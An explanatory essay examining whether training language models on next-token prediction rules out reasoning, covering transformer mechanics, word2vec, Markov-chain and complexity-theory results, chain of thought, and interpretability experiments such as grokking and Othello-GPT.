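# Does learning statistical relationships between words rule out reasoning in neural networks?

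## What the claim says and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They write essays, computer code and mathematical proofs, and people disagree about whether any of this involves reasoning. Some people commonly argue that it doesn't, because training only teaches the network mathematical relationships between words, and a system that has nothing else cannot reason.

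The view appears in both news media and scholarly papers. In an opinion column for the *Western Standard*, a Canadian news site, Lisikh describes what language models do as "No rules, no logic — just statistical guessing". He adds that they cannot deduce anything because their architecture does not implement logical inference. Floridi, Morley and colleagues argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) that the models "generate text based on learned associations rather than performing abductive inferences". Abductive inference goes from evidence to a likely explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They grant that the output often looks like this kind of inference, but attribute the resemblance to the training texts, which are full of reasoning by the people who wrote them.

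The argument starts from two claims: training optimises the prediction of words, and the trained network holds statistical relationships between words. It then infers that such a network cannot reason. One can accept both claims without drawing that inference. Riemer and Peter (2025), in *AI doesn't really 'learn'*, give almost the same account, saying that GPT-4 learns by "encoding mathematical relationships between words (actually, tokens)". They conclude that the model does not learn from its users' conversations and that its answers need checking, but not that it cannot reason. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, does draw a sceptical conclusion. He treats a model as a fixed rule from contexts to next-token probabilities, and takes its reasoning-like outputs to be statistical regularities that carry no guarantee of logical consistency.

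### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and replaces each token with an identifying number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. As the example suggests, a token need not mean anything by itself.

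The network then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. At this point, the token "bat" has the same embedding in a text about caves as in a text about baseball. The network's later steps make the vector more specific to the surrounding text.

Most major language models do this with the same basic design, the transformer, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, the network computes a weight for every earlier token and mixes in information from those tokens according to the weights. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features at this stage if "baseball" came earlier. The feed-forward operation then transforms the vector at each position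 separately. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. To write text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between parameters and activations. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, namely the embeddings and the weights inside the attention and feed-forward layers. They stay fixed while people use the model, which is what Riemer and Peter mean when they say that it does not learn from a chat. Activations, such as the vector for "bat" halfway through the layers, are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they differ from text to text.

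The claim about storage concerns a model's parameters. Any reasoning would have to take place in the activations, which the model computes by applying its fixed parameters to the input text. Similarly, a pocket calculator's wiring is fixed and doesn't store the answer to 417 × 36; the calculator computes it when someone enters the numbers. The comparison is limited because engineers designed the calculator to do arithmetic, while nobody designed a language model's parameters to do anything in particular. But it shows that an accurate description of what a system stores can leave out what the system computes.

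### One training step

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token of existing text. Suppose the text contains "The capital of France is Paris", and suppose that after "is" the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6. The training program computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction went. The loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

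−ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51

Had the model given "Paris" 0.8, the loss would have been 0.22. At 0.01 it would have been 4.6, and at certainty it would have been zero. The program does this at every position of every training text and adds up the results, which in the notation of *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) comes, for a single text, to

L = −Σₖ ln p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

where xₖ is the token at position k and p is the probability the model gave it on the basis of the tokens before it.

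Gradient descent then changes the parameters. For each one, the program computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and moves the parameter a small distance in the opposite direction. The slope of the loss with respect to each token's score equals the probability the model gave that token, minus one if the token is correct. For "Paris" the slope is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the update raises its score. For a rival such as "Lyon", with a probability of 0.1, the slope is +0.1, so the update lowers its score. The program carries the calculation backwards through the stack to find how much each attention weight, feed-forward weight and embedding contributed, and adjusts them accordingly. The next time this sentence appears, the model may give "Paris" a probability of 0.61. Developers repeat this step over trillions of words.

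This procedure does not measure how the network arrived at its probability. If a training text contains the line "4,817 + 2,396 = 7,213", a network that stored the line as a string and a network that added the digits and carried the ones could give the correct answer the same probability, and so have the same loss. They would differ only on sums that were not in the training text. So the claim about training, even where it is accurate, does not establish the claim about storage. Finding out which method a network uses requires examining it after training, and it may well store some answers and calculate others.

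In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, because developers pretrain it to reduce its error in predicting tokens. They argue that this inference ignores the training that comes after pretraining and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of the system. Keller and Eisenmann make the latter point with evolution. Natural selection favours the simple objectives of survival and reproduction, yet animals came to defend territory and form social bonds. This answers the claim that a simple objective can only produce simple processing, but it gives no reason to think that anything comparable has happened in language models. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) offers a weaker reply, that the models are also joke tellers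 and sources of advice to their users. A sceptic can agree with that, since the dispute is over what produces the jokes and the advice.

Even as a description of pretraining, the phrase "predicts the next word" is a little misleading. Researchers often find that the vector at each position in a language model contains more than what helps predict the next token, though on certain artificial tasks they have found nothing extra. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces part of this extra information to the way the training signal travels. Later positions draw on earlier ones through attention, so the loss on a much later token also adjusts what the network computes at earlier positions. Training therefore pushes the parameters to prepare for distant tokens, even though the program scores one token at a time.

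### Training after pretraining

A base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, does little except continue text. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), a column in The Argument attacking the "word guessing" description, tests the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with the prompt "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as the column admits, so the quality of its prose does not show what pretraining can achieve. The example does show that a plausible continuation of a question need not be an answer.

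Developers therefore continue training the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. This changes the training texts but not the loss. They then usually adjust the model using human judgments, so that it more often produces the kind of response that raters preferred.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the scoring rule. The model writes its own attempts at a problem and gets a reward for each one that reaches the correct answer. Suppose it writes eight attempts at 17 × 24, each with some working followed by a result. A program compares each result with 408 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If five attempts match, the average reward is 0.625. In one common method, the training program then raises the probability of all the tokens in the five successful attempts, in proportion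 to 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three, in proportion to 0.625. The calculation uses no reference text, so an attempt in new wording gets the same reward as a copy of a textbook solution if it ends in 408.

Developers use this method to train what the industry calls reasoning models, though the name does not settle whether they reason. These models write a long text, called a chain of thought, before giving their final answer. The claim about training is false as stated for these models, because part of their training scored whole answers for correctness, not for resemblance to any text.

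The correction is limited, though, because the attempts come from a pretrained network, and rewards can only strengthen what that network already writes at least occasionally. If the check compares only the final result, an attempt that makes two mistakes and reaches 408 by luck also gets the full reward. A reader who commented under the column in The Argument raised a different objection, that fine-tuning merely shifts the distribution of predictions and that language models remain next-token predictors at every stage of production. This is correct about the output format, since the network still produces a probability for each possible next token. But after training on rewards, those probabilities are fitted to a different target and no longer estimate how existing texts continue.

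### Networks that learn from other things than words

The phrase "between words" is also too narrow for neural networks in general. Many of the strongest language models process images, audio and video by turning them into tokens. Biologists train networks on the amino-acid sequences of proteins. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Millière and Buckner discuss, was trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello.

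This matters because the inference could rest on either of two reasons. The first is that learning statistical relationships of any kind rules out reasoning. That argument would also cover the protein and Othello networks, so experiments on them would count as evidence for or against it. The second is that words in particular are the problem, because a text-only model learns them without any contact with the things they stand for. This is an argument about meaning, best known from the slogan that language models are "stochastic parrots". Floridi and colleagues, who restrict their analysis to text-only models, use both reasons, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

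### What "reasoning" can mean

People who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether it reasons, because they use the word for different things.

In the behavioural sense, a system reasons if it reaches conclusions that follow from the premises, and still does so when the names, numbers and wording change. The evidence for this comes from tests, especially those with problems that the training data cannot have contained.

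A system reasons, in the computational sense, if it represents intermediate conclusions internally and uses them to produce later ones. For example, if asked how many apples remain when someone buys three bags of four and eats five, such a system would represent the intermediate total, twelve, and use it to reach seven. Answers alone cannot show that this happened, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

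In the agential sense, reasoning means drawing a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian made this a condition on any inference. No single experiment could settle whether a language model meets this condition, because we would first have to say what it means for a model to take something to be true, and whether it has beliefs at all. Millière and Buckner observe that if reasoning requires beliefs and language models have none, then language models do not reason.

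A system can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a database of all possible exchanges. It would pass any behavioural test that fits into a conversation, but it would never compute an intermediate conclusion. Conversely, a network might carry out real intermediate steps when adding two-digit numbers but make mistakes with ten-digit numbers.

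The sceptics' objections also concern different senses of "reasoning". Lisikh writes that language models do not manipulate premises to reach conclusions, which is a claim about computation that researchers can check. Floridi and colleagues object partly that the models falter when a familiar problem changes slightly, which concerns behaviour, and partly that the models have no grasp of truth, which is closer to the agential sense. Højer asks for guarantees of logical consistency, which none of the three definitions requires.

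### Reading activations and changing them

Evidence about what a language model computes comes mostly from three techniques or ideas, which grammar can illustrate. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a model has to match the verb to the plural "keys", not to the nearer word "cabinet". Does it keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural?

A researcher can start with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect specific information in a network's activations. For example, she can run the model on many sentences with subjects labeled singular or plural, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the label from them. If the probe succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information.

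A network's activations may contain information about grammatical number that the network does not use. A warm bonnet is good evidence that a car's engine has been running, but cooling the bonnet does not stop the car. Similarly, the number information could be a by-product of some other computation, while the choice of verb depends on something else, such as the nearest noun. The probe would succeed either way, because the researcher trained it to find the information and its success does not depend on the model's later layers.

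To find out whether the network uses the information, she needs to intervene by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as her hypothesis predicts. Millière and Buckner cite work by Lasri and colleagues, who erased number information from a model's activations and found that its verbs then agreed with their subjects less reliably. This is evidence that the model uses the information, provided the erasure left the rest of the activation intact. Crude damage also causes mistakes, so a convincing intervention produces one specific change that the hypothesis predicted, such as turning a plural verb singular without altering the rest of the sentence.

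With enough interventions, researchers can sometimes map a circuit, the set of internal components and connections that together produce one behaviour. A circuit for verb agreement might consist of attention components that carry the subject's number forward to the verb's position, and feed-forward components at that position that raise the score of "are". Mapping a circuit takes a lot of manual work, and according to Keller and Eisenmann, current methods explain only a narrow subset of what any large model does.

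## Mathematical results on what next-word training stores and allows

### Word2vec and co-occurrence counts

The claim that training only teaches mathematical relationships between words is almost literally true for one family of networks. Word2vec, which researchers at Google released in 2013, learns only vectors for words. It relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar contexts have similar meanings, which the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put forward in the 1950s. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "cup" and "hot", so a program can group them without any information about drinks.

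Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = ln [P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c))]

Here w is a word and c is a context word, meaning a word near it. P(w, c) is the share of all word-context pairs in a text that consist of w and c, P(w) is the share with w as the word, and P(c) is the share with c as the context. Suppose a text yields 1,000,000 pairs, of which 1,000 have "coffee" as the word, 2,000 have "cup" as the context, and 100 have both. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs with both. The PMI is the natural logarithm of the actual count divided by the expected count, so it is ln(100/2) ≈ 3.91 here and would be zero if the words were unrelated.

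Word2vec never calculates this number. In its popular "negative sampling" version, the training program takes a real pair from the text and makes k fake pairs by combining the same word with randomly chosen context words. It then adjusts the vectors so that real pairs have a high dot product and fake pairs a low one. (The dot product of two vectors is what you get by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.) Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot product is best for each pair:

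w · c = PMI(w, c) − ln k

In the coffee example with k = 5, "coffee" appears with "cup" 100 times as a real pair and about 5 × 2 = 10 times as a fake one, so the odds that a given occurrence is real are 10 to 1. Word2vec treats the dot product as the logarithm of these odds. The best value for the dot product is therefore ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which is the PMI of 3.91 minus ln 5.

If we write these values into a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context word, word2vec searches for two smaller matrices whose product reproduces it, which is called factorising the matrix. Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes that the vectors are long enough to fit every cell exactly, which they usually aren't. Their experiments on English Wikipedia used a vocabulary of 189,533 entries, so the matrix had about 36 billion cells. With vectors of length 500, the two smaller matrices hold only 190 million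 numbers. When the vectors are too short for an exact fit, training gets the frequent pairs approximately right at the expense of rare ones. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) later derived the same matrix without the assumption.

Word2vec became famous for analogies. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result lies close to "queen". If the formula held exactly, this arithmetic would just add and subtract PMI values. "Queen" would be the answer if its association with each context word differed from that of "king" by the same amount as that of "woman" differs from that of "man". This regularity in the counts would be enough to produce what can look like reasoning about royalty and gender.

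The arithmetic is also less reliable than the example suggests. The usual test excludes the three input words from the possible answers. Without this exclusion, the nearest vector is often "king" itself, a problem that the linguist Tal Linzen examined in 2016. Success also depends partly on how a method distributes its errors across word pairs. Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec did better on analogies than a standard algebraic method for factorising the same kind of matrix, and they suspected that this was because word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs.

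### Why the result does not cover transformers

*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) classes word2vec as a static method, which gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. Word2vec also ignores word order. Levy and Goldberg defined a word's context as the two words on each side of it, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same word-context pairs. A transformer has to continue the two sentences differently, and it can because its layers compute new vectors for each text.

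A transformer still resembles word2vec at its last step, where it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a vector for that token and a vector for the text so far. Training pushes these scores towards the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, up to a constant. We could write these scores into a matrix too, but it would need a row for every possible text. Word2vec stores the vector for each row as parameters and looks it up, whereas a transformer has to compute it as an activation. Levy and Goldberg's proof does not cover that computation.

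Højer cites their result and asks whether a transformer's additional complexity should change how we think about what it does. It should when the question is about reasoning, because any reasoning would have to happen in that additional complexity. His main argument, however, uses a description that does apply to transformers.

### Language models as Markov processes

A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. In snakes and ladders, for example, your chances of landing on any given square next depend on the square you are on, not on how you got there. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that any language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window (the longest text it can take in) is equivalent to a Markov chain. The state is the entire text in the window. Each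 added token produces a new state, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out.

Højer describes the model as a Markov kernel κ, a rule that assigns to each context x a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the next token. He then defines two properties to describe logical behaviour in such a rule.

The first, transformation invariance, concerns changes to the text that preserve its logic, such as swapping the order of two premises. If t(x) is the changed text, the model has this property when

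V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

where V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. If a model gives the right next token a probability of 0.9 with the premises in one order and 0.7 in the other, the distance is at least 0.2. A perfectly consistent model would have ε = 0.

Inferential invariance concerns rules of logic. Whenever a conclusion y follows from x by a given rule, the model should satisfy

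κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

and continue to do so under the same changes of wording. Take modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". A model that gives the right conclusion a probability of at least 0.97 in every such case has δ = 0.03. The definition does not suit every rule of logic. From "it is raining" one may infer "it is raining or snowing", "it is raining or Tuesday", and so on without end, and these conclusions cannot all have a probability near 1.

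Højer points out that the pretraining loss includes neither ε nor δ. Pretraining fits the model to the texts, and any consistency comes from regularities in those texts. He concludes that apparent logic in a language model is only an approximate invariance of the kernel, and that researchers should say "inference", in the statistical sense of prediction, instead of "reasoning".

A laptop running a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by explicit rules of logic, is also a Markov process. Its memory is finite, so we can treat the complete contents of its memory and processor as its state. If we leave out input from outside, the next state depends only on the current one, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. Yet the laptop reasons in the computational sense. Since the description "Markov process" applies to both the theorem prover and a lookup table, it cannot by itself rule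 out such reasoning.

The online textbook chapter *Markov models* explains that any process depending on its last k states becomes a Markov process if one relabels the states. Zekri and colleagues leave the network's internal structure open, so their proof would hold whether or not the model reasoned. The blog post *Transformers as Markov processes*, by a philosopher who did not find the equivalence obvious, works through the details and lists several researchers who found it obvious.

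Zekri and colleagues also trained a tiny transformer on a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit depends on whether the sum of the previous three is even or odd. With at most three digits of context, there are only 14 possible contexts, so the whole kernel fits in a 14 × 14 table. A program could reproduce the rule by storing an answer for each of the eight three-digit contexts, or by adding the digits and checking whether the sum is even. Both programs would have the same kernel, so we could not tell from the kernel which method a model uses.

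The Markov description does imply a limit on what a model can keep track of without notes in the text. The blog post quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's remark that some languages produced by machines with finitely many states cannot be exactly represented by a Markov chain of finite order, one in which each symbol depends on only a fixed number of previous symbols. For example, a machine with one bit of memory can go through a list of presses on a light switch, however long, and keep track of whether the light is on. A model with access to only the last thousand entries cannot do this for a longer list unless somebody has written the light's state into the text.

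Højer's remaining claim is about how large ε and δ are, which researchers can measure. He cites experiments in which models gave different answers after irrelevant changes of wording, and he infers that the apparent reasoning in such cases reflects regularities in the data. That seems too quick, because if sensitivity to wording proved the absence of reasoning, people wouldn't reason either. He takes the principle of invariance from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who are known for showing that people violate it. Their subjects made different choices when the same options were worded differently.

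### Too many contexts for a table

A language model cannot be a table with a stored prediction for each context, because there are far too many contexts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷ possible contexts of ten tokens. Even a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters would have only one parameter for every 10³⁵ of them. For the full context window of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10⁹⁶³², while the training data contained 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

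Almost all of these contexts are gibberish that nobody will ever type in, but the model returns probabilities for every one of them, including sensible sentences that nobody has written before. It must therefore compress, using some method that covers many contexts with few numbers.

This still falls well short of reasoning. A program that uses only the last token also covers all 10⁴⁷ contexts, with a table of just 50,000 rows, but it would make the same prediction after "two plus two is" as after "the capital of France is". Word2vec doesn't reason either, though it compresses 36 billion cells into 190 million numbers.

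But some ways of compressing are procedures. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a few lines of code can correctly sum any pair by adding digits and carrying ones. The counting argument refutes the idea that a language model only retrieves stored continuations, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned a crude approximation or an algorithm.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

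Computer scientists have studied which algorithms a transformer could run by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one yes-or-no value from their inputs. The relevant class of problems, TC⁰, contains those that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates may compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs yes if more than half of its inputs are yes.

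*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier work showing that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in the complexity class TC⁰. The result assumes that the network stores its numbers with a precision that grows slowly with input length. The limit arises because attention can combine information from thousands of positions at once, but only as many times in succession as there are layers.

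TC⁰ includes multiplying and sorting numbers, but problems with many steps that build on one another seem to lie outside it. One example is working out the final order of five differently coloured cups in a row after a list of 1,000 swaps. The effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the cups. Another is working out from hundreds of statements of the form "if A then B" whether A eventually implies Z. This amounts to finding a path through a network of arrows, a problem known as graph connectivity.

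The word "seems" is necessary because the impossibility depends on an unproven conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey of these results, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), notes that nobody has proved TC⁰ to be smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input length. Most complexity theorists expect TC⁰ to be much smaller. *Let Me Think!* (2025) therefore treats the theorem as evidence, not proof, that transformers cannot decide graph connectivity in one pass.

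The limit also concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas real inputs are finite. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how much a fixed number of layers can handle. The number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Swaps can be combined in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, and so on, so 128 swaps take seven rounds instead of 128 steps. By their estimate, a transformer with 32 layers can solve graph connectivity for up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion. For tracking problems like the one with the cups, the corresponding lengths are 107 and about 440,000 symbols. So the fixed-depth limit by itself does not prevent a large model from drawing a multi-step conclusion in a single pass.

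### What a chain of thought adds

When a model writes text before answering, each token it writes becomes part of its next input. In the cup problem, it can write down the order of the cups after every swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a single pass can easily compute it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much writing intermediate tokens adds to what transformers can compute for an input of length n. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain is small at best. If it grows in proportion to n, transformers can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, which is enough to solve the cups problem. If it can grow as any fixed power of n, they can solve exactly the problems in P.

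The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote, and whether it moved left or right. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it reconstructs the part it needs. It adds up all earlier moves to find the machine's current position, then uses attention to find the last time the machine was there and which symbol it wrote. From that symbol and the machine's current state, the transformer can work out the next step.

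This result bears on the original argument because each step of the simulation is a next-token prediction. Checking whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines is a problem in P, so a transformer with the right parameters would check proofs correctly, one token at a time. Lisikh's objection that the architecture does not implement logical inference is true in that nobody built rules of logic into it, but that doesn't mean the parameters can't implement such rules.

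The construction makes two idealised assumptions: that attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, and that numerical precision grows with the length of the text. Later work has removed part of the first assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought can be as long as necessary. The second assumption matters more for real models because their precision is fixed. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that its test models use 16-bit numbers, and that an earlier proof of this kind explicitly excluded transformers with fixed precision. But physical computers also have finite memory, so none is strictly a Turing machine.

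*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a given transformer can still do without its chain of thought. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach on it. Replacing the chain with something that does not depend on its content, such as meaningless filler, limits the transformer's accuracy to at most this ceiling, however it was trained. One of the paper's tasks resembles the cup problem, with 60 possible final arrangements. If the usual conjecture is right, its ceiling for long inputs is practically the same as guessing, 1 in 60. Small transformers trained to write out the intermediate arrangements solved the task at every length tested, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those arrangements.

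The model therefore needs the written steps to solve such tasks. The theorem does not establish whether it also needs them for easier tasks, which it might solve in a single pass and then add an explanation afterward.

All of these theorems concern what is possible with some choice of parameters. They don't establish whether gradient descent finds such parameters, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theorems to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. Merrill and Sabharwal provide some small-scale evidence in their 2025 paper. They trained transformers on difficult tracking problems and found that the number of layers needed for successful training closely matched their theory.

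### Plausible text and valid conclusions

Even if a transformer can in principle draw valid conclusions, pretraining may do little to encourage this. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that pretraining optimizes for statistically plausible text, whether or not it is valid. They argue that selecting texts carefully would not remove the difference between plausibility and validity, because even good textbooks contain wrong answers. A textbook may show a common mistake to explain it, and a model that predicts the book well has to predict the mistake.

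They illustrate this with the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The valid continuation is "Sam made dinner". A model could produce it without taking any account of the word "if", using two simple mechanisms that earlier researchers had found in language models. One picks the name that has appeared only once, which is "Sam". The other then copies the words that followed "Sam" earlier in the prompt.

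If the second premise is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same mechanisms produce "Ann had lunch". This is a fallacy called affirming the consequent, since Sam might have made dinner anyway. Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 7,600 prompts of the valid form and 7,600 matching prompts of the invalid form. Most models gave the predicted continuation to most prompts of both kinds. The other models also committed the fallacy, but tended to garble the conclusion slightly, as in "Ann had dinner".

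The experiment shows that a correct answer to the first prompt is poor evidence of reasoning. The researchers looked only at the output, so they can't tell whether the two copying mechanisms produced the answers. People also commit this fallacy, partly because "if" in everyday speech often means "if and only if". Read that way, both continuations are valid, and a model that had learned the everyday use of the word would give the same answers.

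Calling valid conclusions merely a "coincidental" by-product of pretraining does not show that a network lacks the ability to reach them. Chan and colleagues compare a base model to an image classifier trained to recognise tumours and then tested on recognising the patient's gender. The classifier's training is a good reason not to treat its mistakes about gender as a bias in how it approaches that task. But if it identified gender reliably, it would have that ability, whatever its developers had intended. Plausibility and validity also often coincide. In a correct proof, the next line usually follows from the earlier ones, so a network that can tell what follows will predict that line better. How far pretraining produces such a network is an empirical question.

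Chan and colleagues limit their argument to base models. Later training on successful responses to instructions, or on rewards for correct answers, does select for correctness, so they consider it fair to judge the resulting models by that standard. They admit that the boundary is blurred, because developers often mix questions with correct answers into the pretraining data. They reply that pretraining data also contains plenty of unfiltered bad reasoning, whereas the data for later training is deliberately selected.

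The mismatch between plausible and valid text is therefore at most part of the reason the chatbots people use make mistakes. Further training may also remove mistakes found in base models and change the mechanisms found there. Chan and colleagues list five studies that traced the internal mechanisms behind language models' reasoning, and all five examined only base models.

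## Experiments on small networks trained from scratch

Researchers train small networks on artificial tasks to find out which procedures gradient descent produces. They write the training data themselves, so they know which examples it contains and can test the network on examples it hasn't seen. A small network may also be simple enough for them to work out its whole procedure, which nobody has done for a large language model.

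### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine is two, because the count starts again after twelve. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Given "50 80 =", it had to predict 17, since 130 − 113 = 17. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that 50 comes after 49.

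There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it on the same questions. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. This kind of delayed generalisation is called grokking.

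They then worked out the network's method from its parameters and activations. It converts each number into an angle and adds the angles. It does this at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, where the angle between neighbouring numbers is 2πk/113 radians. With k = 14, this angle is about 44.6°. After subtracting full turns, we get 70° for 50 and 328° for 80. These add up to 398°, which is the same direction as 38°, the angle for 17.

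The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which its embeddings supply for a and b. The attention and feed-forward operations combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 50 and 80 with k = 14, the first line comes to 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79, the cosine of 38°. The output step then compares this angle with that of every possible answer c:

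cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The logit for c is its score before the network converts scores into probabilities. It is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies. For c = 17, a + b − c is 113. Multiplying 113 by w gives a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines equal 1. If every weight were 1, the score would be 5. For c = 18, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, so the score would be −1.97.

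A single frequency would not separate the answers clearly. At k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as 17. But at k = 35, 25 scores −0.99, so 17 has the higher total.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses these sines and cosines by changing its activations. Their account implies that the feed-forward layer passes on its result along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they kept only the activations along these directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed only these activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. They also replaced 433 of the layer's 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change.

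The network began building this algorithm long before its test results improved. It memorised the training answers in the first 1,400 passes, and the trigonometric circuit grew over the next 8,000. The memorised solution faded and the test accuracy jumped only after that. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training. The algorithm works with smaller parameters than the memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks never generalised. So with this little data, the prediction loss alone did not favour the algorithm over the table. With enough data, though, networks learned the training and test questions at about the same time.

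Other networks solve the same task differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who named this algorithm "clock", found an alternative they called "pizza", and showed that a network can contain several algorithms in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can change which mechanism a network learns. Correct answers on new questions are therefore not enough to identify the algorithm that produced them.

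Addition is a mathematical relationship between numbers, so the popular account of training is accurate for this network, which learned how the tokens 50, 80 and 17 are related. But it learned the relationship as a procedure with intermediate results, and the procedure works for thousands of questions that were not in its training data.

### A game board inside a network

Modular addition takes only one operation, whereas the legal moves in the board game Othello depend on the whole game so far. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

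In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square where players can place a disc. The training data contained no rules, colours or pictures of the board. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that begin on C5, one of the four possible opening squares. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

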